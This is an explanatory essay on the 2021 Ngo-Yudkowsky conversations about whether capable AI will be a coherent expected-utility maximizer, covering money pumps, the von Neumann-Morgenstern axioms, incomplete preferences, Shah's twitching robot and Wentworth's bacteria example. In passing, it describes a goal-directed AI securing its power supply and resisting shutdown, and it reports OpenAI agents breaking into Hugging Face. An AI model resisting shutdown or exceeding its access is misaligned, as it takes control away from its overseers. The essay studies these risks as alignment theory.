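# Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains, coherence and expected utility

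## The September 2021 exchange and what divided the two

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held three long conversations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability. They discussed how such a system would think and how hard it would be to make it do what its builders want. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had warned for years that AGI could kill everyone. By 2021 he thought this was likely if the field stayed on its course. Ngo, a safety researcher who had earlier worked at the AI company DeepMind, took the danger seriously but was unsure how hard the problem was. He thought it looked easier in some important respects than it had a decade earlier.

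On 14 September, in the third conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, can be used to predict how a very capable AI will think. They also disagreed about whether dangerous ability will arrive suddenly or only after years of milder AI from which people could learn. They argued in writing on a Discord server that MIRI had set up, with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, as moderator. MIRI published the logs that November with very little editing, so they include false starts and places where each man misread the other.

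In the sessions of 5 and 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky had asked how far AI can go before it becomes dangerous. Ngo thought a system might understand mathematics or science much better than any person while remaining poor at pursuing goals. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do various reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that the skills are too closely related, just as a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not you wanted that. He allowed that a superhuman theorem-prover without goals might be possible, but didn't think it would save anyone. He thought somebody has to use the first AGI for a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal one, and that such feats require the dangerous kind of thinking.

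At the end of the second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky deferred "too much to one very high-level abstraction" in his claims about this sort of thinking, as he had in his old claims about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky answered that this might be what failing to grasp an abstraction feels like from the inside. They had no time to examine the criticism, and Soares picked it as the place to resume.

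### The terms

Yudkowsky calls the dangerous sort of thinking consequentialism, by which he means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, not the moral theory of the same name. A cat does this when it changes course because the mouse has, and it doesn't need to put any of this into words. Yudkowsky complained that people kept looking for explicit deliberation and, when they didn't find it, concluded that there was no consequentialism.

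A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, tea might get 10, coffee 4 and no drink 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of tea or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose it over a guaranteed coffee at 4.

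Coherence means having preferences and beliefs that fit together, so that the agent does not defeat its own aims. Yudkowsky's example of incoherence is somebody who pays five apples for a thing on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the two oranges for four apples and is an apple down. (Theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.)

Recursive self-improvement is an AI improving its own design, which makes it better at making further improvements. For example, a program might rewrite its own learning algorithm, and the new version might find rewrites that the old one could not. Such loops can be weak or strong. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky considered the objection that progress in computing is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He proposed imagining that Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had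 computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and asking how much the pace of chip improvement would change. The loop is weak if the pace would hardly change.

### The precedent of 2008

That post was part of a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve extremely fast once it passed some threshold, and self-improvement was his strongest argument. Hanson doubted this. As Yudkowsky remembers the debate, Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over from one to the next.

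Then deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data and computing power, made AI much better and much more general. This happened because people added chips and data, not because the networks redesigned themselves. Ngo opened on 14 September with this history. He thought Yudkowsky had paid too much attention to a powerful abstraction, optimization applied to itself, and too little to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He thought the same might prove true of consequentialism. Both men agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, as would a large amount of recursive self-improvement, but they disagreed about how much other factors would shape the years before anyone built a strongly consequentialist AI.

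Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed something but rejected the diagnosis. He said "messiness" doesn't help a forecaster unless it pushes in a predictable direction. Ngo thought it does, away from the abstraction. Yudkowsky thought his mistake was close to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which is that people usually fail at some dull early step, well before the interesting step where they enjoy imagining failure. For example, a start-up that cannot hire enough programmers to build its app never finds out whether the app would scale to a million users, though its founders' ideas about scaling may have been good.

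In 2008, by this account, Yudkowsky worked on his strongest argument against Hanson and overlooked a more mundane way Hanson could be wrong, which was that engineers could make progress by applying ten thousand specialized chips to a problem. Ngo remarked that this sounded more like an Earlier Success. Yudkowsky replied that it was an earlier failure of Hanson's arguments and did not undermine his own. He had always offered self-improvement as the way a sufficiently capable AGI would go far beyond human level, not as the way AI would first reach human level.

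Ngo suspected that the difference between a messy abstraction and a misapplied one was mostly semantic, which is not quite right. If the idea of recursive self-improvement were too messy to use, the evidence would be a strongly self-improving AI that failed to take off. Nobody had a strongly self-improving AI to observe in 2021, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that the argument was untested. But that defends only the argument and not the forecast, which Ngo challenged next.

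An argument about the wrong subject, he said, carries an unstated premise: that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Once that premise is written down, the correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky's answer was "Sure", with the remark that people should learn to say such premises out loud. Ngo then set out three claims:

1. Yudkowsky's case that consequentialism leads to extinction needs a premise of this kind.
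2. A surprising revolution in AI would make the premise harder to believe, even if nobody knows in advance which revolution it will be.
3. Somebody who learned in 2008 that such a revolution was coming should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was important for understanding AGI and its risks.

These claims lower the forecast without changing the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a probability of 0.9 that Yudkowsky is right about the behavior of strongly consequentialist AI, and a probability of 0.5 that, if he is, such AI determines how things go. The forecast then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For self-improvement, deep learning left the first probability about the same and lowered the second. Ngo was asking Yudkowsky to apply a similar discount to consequentialism.

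### Miracles

Yudkowsky agreed that another surprising revolution might well come before AGI, but he took no comfort from it. He said that expecting a particular revolution with particular benefits was "conjuring expected good from nowhere", like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. He had already allowed for surprises, which he called miracles, and he asked why anyone should suspect that his model would break in that particular place.

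On 8 September, Yudkowsky said that people must keep their minds open for a miracle. Ngo took "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, so he did not realize that this was practical advice. Yudkowsky had meant it as advice, and noted that events of truly negligible probability are not much use in plans. Ngo asked how likely he thought it was that a miracle would save humanity. Yudkowsky disliked giving a number, but when Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, he said less.

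The 10% figure concerns the chance that a lucky surprise would avert disaster, not the chance that Yudkowsky was wrong. He added that the number was low largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of such a surprise, and less because the surprise itself was unlikely. So he could think it fairly likely that his picture of AI would fail somewhere and still expect disaster. Ngo's second claim was about the chance of that failure, so for a while the two men were discussing different quantities. Ngo seems to have sensed this, since he said he was now "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky described the remaining difference as something that his model forbids and Ngo's does not. Ngo half accepted that, saying he had no specific escape from consequentialism in mind, only a broad range of ways in which Yudkowsky might be wrong about it.

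The possibility of a surprise is also little comfort because, even if a forecaster's premise turns out to be wrong, what replaces it may be no safer. Deep learning was a surprise, and it brought powerful AI sooner than most people had expected.

### When one failed abstraction counts against another

The 2008 forecasting error counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion about consequentialism only if something connects the two, such as the way he reasons. If he reached both conclusions by following the most interesting argument and assuming, without saying so, that nothing else would get in the way, then the error is a reason to trust that habit less. He granted much of this, saying that if he was wrong about other things, it would be plausible that he was wrong in similar ways.

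Still, this is one miss, and it came in a debate where events went further against Hanson than against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also denied that the two ideas had ever been the two central ideas in his thinking. He said he talked about self-improvement because Hanson got stuck there, and about consequentialism because later readers did, and that looking for a deeper link was "overexplaining an accident". For the same reason, he asked readers of the logs not to write that his "main idea" was this or that. For a reader who knows nothing else about the two ideas, the miss seems to justify a modest discount.

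The connection could also lie in the subject matter, but then the analogy needs more support. Recursive self-improvement was one route to high ability, and it became less relevant because engineers found another. Consequentialism can become less relevant in the same way only if there is also a route that avoids it. Yudkowsky did not rule out such a route, but he said that nobody gets one by default, because the consequentialism is in the work, whatever does the work. Soares expanded on this in his notes between the sessions. He argued that a plan that reliably forces events toward some narrow result has to contain ways of noticing obstacles and correcting for them, and that these make it frightening if it aims at the wrong result. This would be true whoever or whatever wrote the plan, including a new kind of neural network.

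If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about this, the analogy fails at the point most important to Ngo's argument. It holds if very large numbers of shallow learned patterns can produce first-rate science and engineering without any general steering toward outcomes. Yudkowsky counted a nanotechnology designer made of such patterns, one that never learns enough to understand the larger picture that includes humans, among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance. The precedent of 2008 therefore can't settle the matter, which depends on facts about minds and machines that were mostly unavailable in 2021.

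The precedent does support a weaker conclusion about timing. Self-improvement still came, but late, after more than a decade of rapid progress that owed little to it. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), an essay on the risks of self-improvement, cites the Anthropic Institute's argument from May 2026, made with internal figures, that AI is already accelerating AI development. If consequentialism follows the same course, strongly consequentialist AI will still arrive, but after a period in which AI is very useful and not yet able to take over. Yudkowsky partly accepted this elsewhere in 2021, writing that scaling without self-improvement made it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he was not sure that this would help.

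### What remained

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the rest of the session discussing the standing of expected utility theory and Ngo's complaint that it had made no successful advance predictions. They also digressed into government competence. Yudkowsky expected governments to do nothing in advance or to do the wrong thing, and Ngo thought he was choosing the most pessimistic interpretations of the record.

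Near the end, Soares suggested that the main disagreement was over a "half-capable" window between systems that memorize shallow patterns and systems that steer hard toward outcomes. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would pass through this window slowly, he said, while much of Ngo's hope lay there. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed for such a window but that he mostly did not expect one. Asked for something that AI could not do without the world ending, he named a nanosystem or biosystem able to make two strawberries identical down to the cells. As the discussion ended, Ngo said that their disagreement depended to a surprising extent on how fast AI would take off. He asked Yudkowsky to respond to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that argues for a gradual takeoff, and Yudkowsky and Christiano took up that argument in a separate conversation.

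Ngo and Yudkowsky left two questions unresolved. One is whether AI capable enough to decide humanity's future will approximate an expected utility maximizer, and so steer consistently toward some outcome, whether or not its makers intended that outcome. The other is whether there will be an intermediate period before such AI exists, long enough for people to learn from the AI they have.

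## What the coherence theorems prove and what they leave open

Yudkowsky expects very capable AI to approximate an expected utility maximizer partly because departing from expected utility makes an agent worse off. A money pump is the simplest illustration. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but three cents less, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating the trades. An agent that ranked the three fruits in any consistent order would refuse at least one of them.

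### From four axioms to a utility function

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known coherence theorem. It concerns choices among lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and it assumes four things about the agent:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it prefers tea to water.
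- Continuity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing, some gamble between tea and nothing is exactly as good to it as coffee.
- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice.

For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. Continuity makes it possible to assign the utilities. If tea is set at 10 and getting nothing at 0, and the agent finds coffee exactly as good as a 40% chance of tea, then coffee has a utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. These three numbers determine every choice among mixtures of the three outcomes. For example, a 90% chance of coffee with a 10% chance of tea has an expected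 utility of 4.6, so the agent prefers the even chance of tea or nothing, which has 5.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, a list of what the agent picks from each pair has 45 entries. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes can replace the list. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, but for an agent that meets all four conditions, ten numbers, one per outcome, are still enough to describe its choices.

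The theorem does not restrict what those numbers are. An agent that gives its highest number to human flourishing and one that gives it to a planet covered in staples can both satisfy the axioms. Shah also imagines a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. That universe has no real lotteries, so little of the theorem remains except transitivity, and it would be very odd if human extinction followed from transitivity. Yet the usual worries about AI seem just as serious there, so they must rest on something other than the theorem.

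### Incomplete preferences

The theorem assumes its four conditions. Money pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should meet them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that these arguments fail to justify completeness, and that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid a sure loss.

His argument depends on the difference between valuing two things equally and having no preference between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a free week in Rome (A) and a free week in Paris (B). If she valued them exactly equally, a one-dollar fee on the Rome trip would make her prefer Paris, but for most people it wouldn't. She still has no preference between Paris and Rome with the fee (A−), although she certainly prefers A to A−. No utility function fits her, because B would need the same number as both A and A−, while A would need a higher number than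 A−.

This could expose her to a money pump. She swaps A for B, since she doesn't prefer A to B, and then swaps B for A−, which leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had kept A. She can avoid this sure loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A, she then refuses to swap B for A−. Her preferences stay incomplete, and she only has to remember earlier offers.

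But Yudkowsky says an agent also does badly if it passes up free money, and incomplete preferences are harder to defend by that standard. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, also in 2023, modeled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members must all consent to any change. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two changes the committee is offered. One is worth +10 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. Whichever change is offered, one member vetoes it. If the members agree beforehand to accept either one, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. So they have a reason to agree, and once they do, the committee behaves, for these choices, like one agent with a single utility function.

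That seems a fair reply for agents that can foresee such offers and bind themselves in advance. But it shows only that an agent may drift toward complete preferences, which is much weaker than proving that it must have them. Thornley has proposed using this gap by training AI to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that it has no reason to spend resources on preventing shutdown.

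### What a utility function ranges over

Ngo asked what entities a utility function ranges over, for example in the case of a human, but did not dispute the axioms. Yudkowsky suggested that he take an agent whose choices allegedly can't obey expected utility, work out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up, and repeat the exercise a few dozen times. Ngo tried the example of an agent that refuses offers of money because of a high-level concept such as honour.

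Whether such an agent loses anything depends on the answer to Ngo's question. Suppose it turns down an offer of $100 to break a promise. It has given up $100 if outcomes are bank balances, but if outcomes include whether it kept its word, it has chosen the outcome it prefers.

Yudkowsky thought honour might help to achieve some further outcome, as when a trader known for keeping promises earns more than $100 from people who trust her. If it doesn't, he thought, pressure to achieve other outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo objected that evolution did produce such concepts, mentioning the instinct not to kill, even though people often don't see them as means to an end. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that people are bad at noticing the consequentialist structure of their own minds.

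When Yudkowsky said that "you" can see honour as helping to reach a destination, Ngo took "you" to mean the agent, but Yudkowsky meant an outside observer. He said it would not have occurred to him to credit anything short of a superintelligence with that much insight into itself.

An onlooker has a lot of freedom, however. If he may choose the destination after watching the behavior, is there any behavior for which he could not find one? Shah had argued in 2018, when he was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, that there is none. His construction, which others had published before him, starts from an agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history. Define

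U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can do better, so the agent maximizes U. Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. If it twitches left, right, left, it scores three out of three.

A co-author on an earlier paper that used the same construction noted that it needs a fix if an episode can end early. Suppose the policy leads straight to shutdown and collects 1 point. An agent that departed from the policy once to avoid shutdown, then followed it for two steps, would collect 2. The fix is to give 0 points forever after the first departure.

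Nobody can exploit Shah's twitching robot, and it is no threat to anyone. It is just a random number generator wired to some motors, and its utility function would rate even a breakdown as optimal, whenever it happened. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible, by contrast, would have reason to secure its power supply and stop people from switching it off.

The trick works because U is defined over histories. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives an everyday example. A traveler pays to fly to Paris, pays again to fly home, and ends where she began, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent trading around the circle of fruit might enjoy trading and think three cents a fair price.

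If the utility function ranges over world states and the agent wants money, that excuse fails, because the agent ends up with the same apple and less money. But world states leave out much that people care about, including honour. Whether somebody is keeping her word depends on what she promised earlier, and the current world state may contain no trace of that promise. Ngo's example therefore favours defining utility over histories, in which case the theorem rules out almost no observable behaviour.

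Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed AI and that nobody would bother to build a superintelligent AI that only twitches, and he did not conclude that AI will be harmless. His point was that these are facts about people and how they build things, so an argument that uses them no longer rests on the theorem alone.

### From weak goals to strong ones

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, agreed with Shah's main argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed what Shah was refuting. She took him to be claiming that expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of an agent if that agent is goal-directed. Shah accepted that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think. Kosoy concluded from the twitching robot that the theorem's assumptions are too weak for studying goal-directed behavior, and that theorists should look for better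 ones.

Another reviewer complained that the slogan "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" is badly misleading. Once you specify what counts as a resource and an outcome, coherence theorems have implications for real systems that could turn out to be false. You can also conclude more from them if you know what a system would do in circumstances that never arose. Shah agreed with all of this. He had been attacking a more abstract argument, which infers that an AI is dangerous from its being intelligent, without any of those details.

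A further objection was that most policies are physically impossible to build, because writing one out as a table of histories and actions would take more matter than the universe contains. Real systems must be simpler, and perhaps simpler systems are more likely to have something like goals. Shah broadly agreed but pointed out that the twitching robot is simple too.

Grace responded differently, writing that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while a forecaster cares about probability. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, as long as it makes some behaviors more likely than others. She added that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

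In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants the user to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace adds that the people who build an AI, or a selection process that rewards success, may also make it more coherent, and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

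She also argues that the change will usually make the agent more goal-directed. An agent that trades anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a fixed rate, say twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding a dolphin. After the change, it wants roughly what it wanted before and wastes less in getting it. She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences to begin with.

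In the discussion that followed, she and Shah mostly agreed. Coherence arguments may support the step from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah had doubts about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. He thought it fairly plausible but not obvious, and said it was at best questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything.

Ngo was less satisfied. He thought nobody knew what Grace's claim meant, though he did not think it was false. Her argument needs preferences that exist inside the agent, separately from its behavior. But in a footnote she says that a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances would count as such a preference, which again describes behavior.

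He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about these points, such as that having more is always good. People also die if they take too much damage, so something in them must correspond to health points, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that doctors understand health.

One commenter liked the analogy but used it to argue the other side. The commenter suggested it would be a great advance if somebody proved that the best way to do triage involves giving each patient a number that falls with each injury. Ngo agreed that it would be, for triage, but he worried about someone trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, when what matters in a liver is its cells and metabolic pathways. He argued that people who design or analyze AGI in terms of utilities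 are making a similar mistake, because understanding goals requires talking about concepts, instincts and desires, and the roles they play in thought.

How much this weakens Yudkowsky's argument depends on what he needs the theory to predict. If a system already pursues outcomes competently, we can predict, without knowing its internals, that it will avoid obvious waste and work around obstacles. But predicting whether a given method of training a neural network will produce such a system, and which outcomes that system will pursue, requires knowing how the internals work.

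### Training as the missing premise

Yudkowsky returned to Shah's argument in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and cited the break-in as support for his own position. After restating the example of circular fruit trades, he argued that in practice, almost any reinforcement learning (training by reward) that grades later outcomes gives worse grades to strategies that run in circles. Natural selection also penalizes such strategies, he wrote, which is why most organisms behave as if they had ranked desires. He granted that an AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but said training would eliminate it. He wrote that Shah's objection "entirely failed to track what the original argument was about", and asked whether he was missing something.

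The answer he got was that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason still to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things such as seizing resources. The first part needs its own argument, because an agent that wanted only to avoid planning and act at random would satisfy that desire perfectly without doing anything alarming. Training that grades outcomes is one such argument, and the commenter thought it valid because companies already train AI this way. But that argument depends on a fact about training that is not part of the theorem.

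This seems right, and the two sides disagree less than the tone suggests. The same commenter very strongly expected that, by default, powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he denied that anybody had proved it, and he thought the remaining possibility that it won't was important for alignment research. Shah had also written that he accepts that the AI will be goal-directed once somebody adds a premise of this kind.

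The premise is also less general than a theorem, because training removes circular behavior only where that behavior lowers the grade. If a grader checks whether the agent ends up with an apple and ignores the three cents, the circular behavior can survive. A preference that never affects behavior during training can survive too. A developer may also grade the steps an AI takes, for example by whether a person approves of each one, which gives the AI less reason to care about distant results. So the strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on what developers reward and how far in the future the rewarded outcomes are.

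### Ngo's alternative

In 2025 Ngo sketched a replacement for the single utility function, which he calls coalitional agency. It treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals and beliefs. Adding up the members' utilities with fixed weights would make the whole coalition an expected utility maximizer, but Ngo objects that this gives each member a reason to exaggerate. If one part of a mind wants to go to the mountains and another to the sea, the part that overstates its wishes more will get its way. He therefore looks for ways of making decisions that give members no reason to misrepresent what they want.

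On this account, a mind becomes coherent to the degree that its parts cooperate, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's committee becomes coherent through a binding agreement. Ngo offered the idea as a direction for research, and it does not yet have a central result comparable to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

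## Whether evolution and human behaviour support the theory

People usually trust a scientific theory because its predictions have come true. After a break on 14 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether expected utility theory had made any successful predictions, perhaps in economics.

Yudkowsky thought economics was far too narrow a place to look for evidence. He offered the Apollo program as much deeper evidence, since evolution shaped humans to run around on the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions that somebody had made using the theory, not for evidence in general.

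Yudkowsky said that novel predictions are rare because people have usually already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imagined skeptic objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates, and when told that the prediction is about orgasms, he says that this is just common sense. Yudkowsky's answer is that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and that without evolution, organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

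Yudkowsky thought expected utility theory was in the same position. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and act to get what they want most by the routes they think most likely to work. If a regulation stops somebody from making money in one way, she will look for another way that gets around it. (He also offered a prediction about trained neural networks, but nobody could check it in 2021.)

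Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence, and that most predictions of a good theory won't be new. But biologists have also derived novel predictions from evolution, and he expected expected utility theory to produce them too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Capable people have often been badly wrong about how well an elegant theory fits data they already had, and Ngo thought advance prediction was about the only reliable protection against this. He said that many people have overapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is hard to tell who has without asking them for advance predictions.

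Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major cases of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people have already seen what both can do. In his view, people can either reason carefully about what each theory implies for those cases or profess modesty while relying on theories they haven't stated. Ngo thought that having only two cases made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about either.

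An old fact can support a theory as well as a new one can, but only if the fact would be less likely on rival theories. Suppose expected utility theory makes it certain that people want some things more than others, and a rival theory makes it 90% likely. Observing the fact then multiplies the odds in favor of expected utility theory by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ngo's picture of the mind, made of concepts, instincts and desires, surely makes that fact likely too. In its exact form, expected utility theory makes the distinctive prediction that preferences satisfy the four axioms, but people often violate one of them, independence. So human behavior supports Yudkowsky only if he claims a rough fit, and the rival theories also predict a rough fit.

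### Probability theory as a test case

Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo was imagining something more complicated than Yudkowsky meant. He asked whether numbers, addition and probability count as deep theories. Ngo said they do, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. When Yudkowsky asked for one from probability, Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a bell curve. For example, before you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, you can use the theorem to predict that there is about a 95% chance of getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads.

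Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could cite every algorithm that uses expected utility, including optimal stopping algorithms, which tell you when to end a search and accept the best offer. He thought doing so would be too easy, and not very relevant to whether AGI will contain anything similar. Ngo found these examples better than nothing but still unsatisfying, because he thought they depended on shallower properties of the theory.

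Yudkowsky seems right that the example proves less than Ngo wanted. If the coin gave 6,000 heads, people would conclude that it was biased or that the tosses were not independent, rather than doubt the theorem. Similarly, an observation could show that a particular mind does not meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, but it could not refute the proof. A useful prediction therefore requires specifying what in the world corresponds to the utilities.

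### Wentworth's bacteria

In the public discussion after MIRI released the log, one reader argued that a theory can follow so directly from well-established facts that complaints about missing predictions do little to weaken it. Someone who knows how the conservation of energy follows from symmetries in physical law will want a critic to show an error in the derivation. On this view, a critic of expected utility theory has to identify some feature of AI that makes the theory inapplicable.

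Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He pointed out that people have also proposed deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic and much else, and that nobody should believe every such theory until someone refutes it. Being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI felt to him like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, which also has flows and turbulence. He admitted he was exaggerating, since he did think there was something very important in consequentialism, but he wanted Yudkowsky to explain it in a way that someone offering only a metaphor could not.

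When another reader asked for an example of a nontrivial prediction, John Wentworth gave one about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A, since its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. The obvious guess is that it does not do both at once, which would waste energy. Wentworth extended this guess to the cell's whole network of reactions. He predicted that at any given time, one can assign a value to each chemical and to energy such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

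For example, let A be worth 3, B worth 2 and a unit of energy worth 1. Turning A into B plus one unit of energy uses up 3 and yields 2 + 1 = 3, so the cell may run this reaction. Turning B plus two units of energy back into A uses up 2 + 2 = 4 and yields only 3, so the cell should suppress it. A cell that ran both would end each cycle with the same amount of A but one less unit of energy, like the agent that paid to trade its fruit in a circle.

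No single set of values would justify running both reactions. If A, B and E stand for the three values, the first reaction is justified only if A ≤ B + E, and the second only if B + 2E ≤ A. Together these require 2E ≤ E, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. But the values can change with circumstances. If A becomes scarce and its value rises to 4, the cell may run the second reaction and should suppress the first.

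The argument so far involves utility but not probability. Wentworth sketched an extension to resources that an organism stores, such as fat. The value of fat now should be a weighted average of its values in the environments that may come next, with the same weights used for every stored resource. If fat is worth 9 in a famine and 1 otherwise, and famine has a weight of a quarter, fat should now be worth 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.

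Wentworth had seen no experiments on this, so he counted it as an advance prediction. He expected some exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to changes, and his simple model leaves out those benefits. Another reader worried that the theory could then fit whatever the cell did. Wentworth answered that his explanation for the exceptions was also a prediction. If biologists examined an exception and found that the cell gained nothing useful from the energy it burned, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory". In practice it would be hard to know when to stop looking for a hidden benefit, but the prediction could still turn out to be wrong.

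Ngo called the example very useful and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to help people understand Yudkowsky. The example gives Ngo the kind of prediction he asked for, though the prediction has not yet been confirmed. Even if it is, it will show that natural selection removes waste, but not that it produces minds that plan. Bacteria don't plan, and Wentworth himself said that coherence and consequentialism can each occur without much of the other. For example, an AI with huge resources might reach its goal while wasting most of them.

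### Reinforcement learning as applied utility theory

Another reader asked whether Ngo would accept the successes of reinforcement learning as predictions, since it is more or less expected utility theory turned into engineering. Much of reinforcement learning depends on the Bellman equation, which says how the value of a situation must relate to the values of the situations that can follow it. If chance plays no part, it reads

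V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that results. (If chance does play a part, V(s′) becomes an average weighted by probability.) A program can begin with random values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation, and then act well by always choosing the action that leads to the highest total. DeepMind used a neural network version of this to play Atari games.

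In 2024 Wentworth used a small number game to explain what the equation demands, in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has four moves:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, so r is zero until the end. Suppose the score equals the final number, and the player holds 23 with two moves left. The four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. With one move left, the best final scores from those numbers are 70, 76, 24 and 72, so 23 has a value of 76 with two moves left. The best move is to 25, even though 70 looks better at first. If a program stored any other value for 23 with two moves left, you could detect the error by comparing five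 stored numbers, without checking the rest of the game.

Because the equation applies whatever values the final outcomes have, you can show that a system is not maximizing any utility over those outcomes without knowing its goals. The test fails if the system can earn rewards along the way, because you can then choose rewards that make any set of values consistent. Wentworth concluded that coherence puts real limits only on long-term planning. Shah's robot could likewise count as coherent if it earned a point for every twitch.

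Ngo said only that examples like reinforcement learning were very helpful, and that he would have to think much more before deciding how far they supported Yudkowsky. His caution was reasonable, because engineers put the Bellman equation into these programs on purpose. The programs' success shows that the mathematics is useful for building agents. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's prediction that the same structure will appear in minds whose makers did not put it there.

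### Planets and calculus

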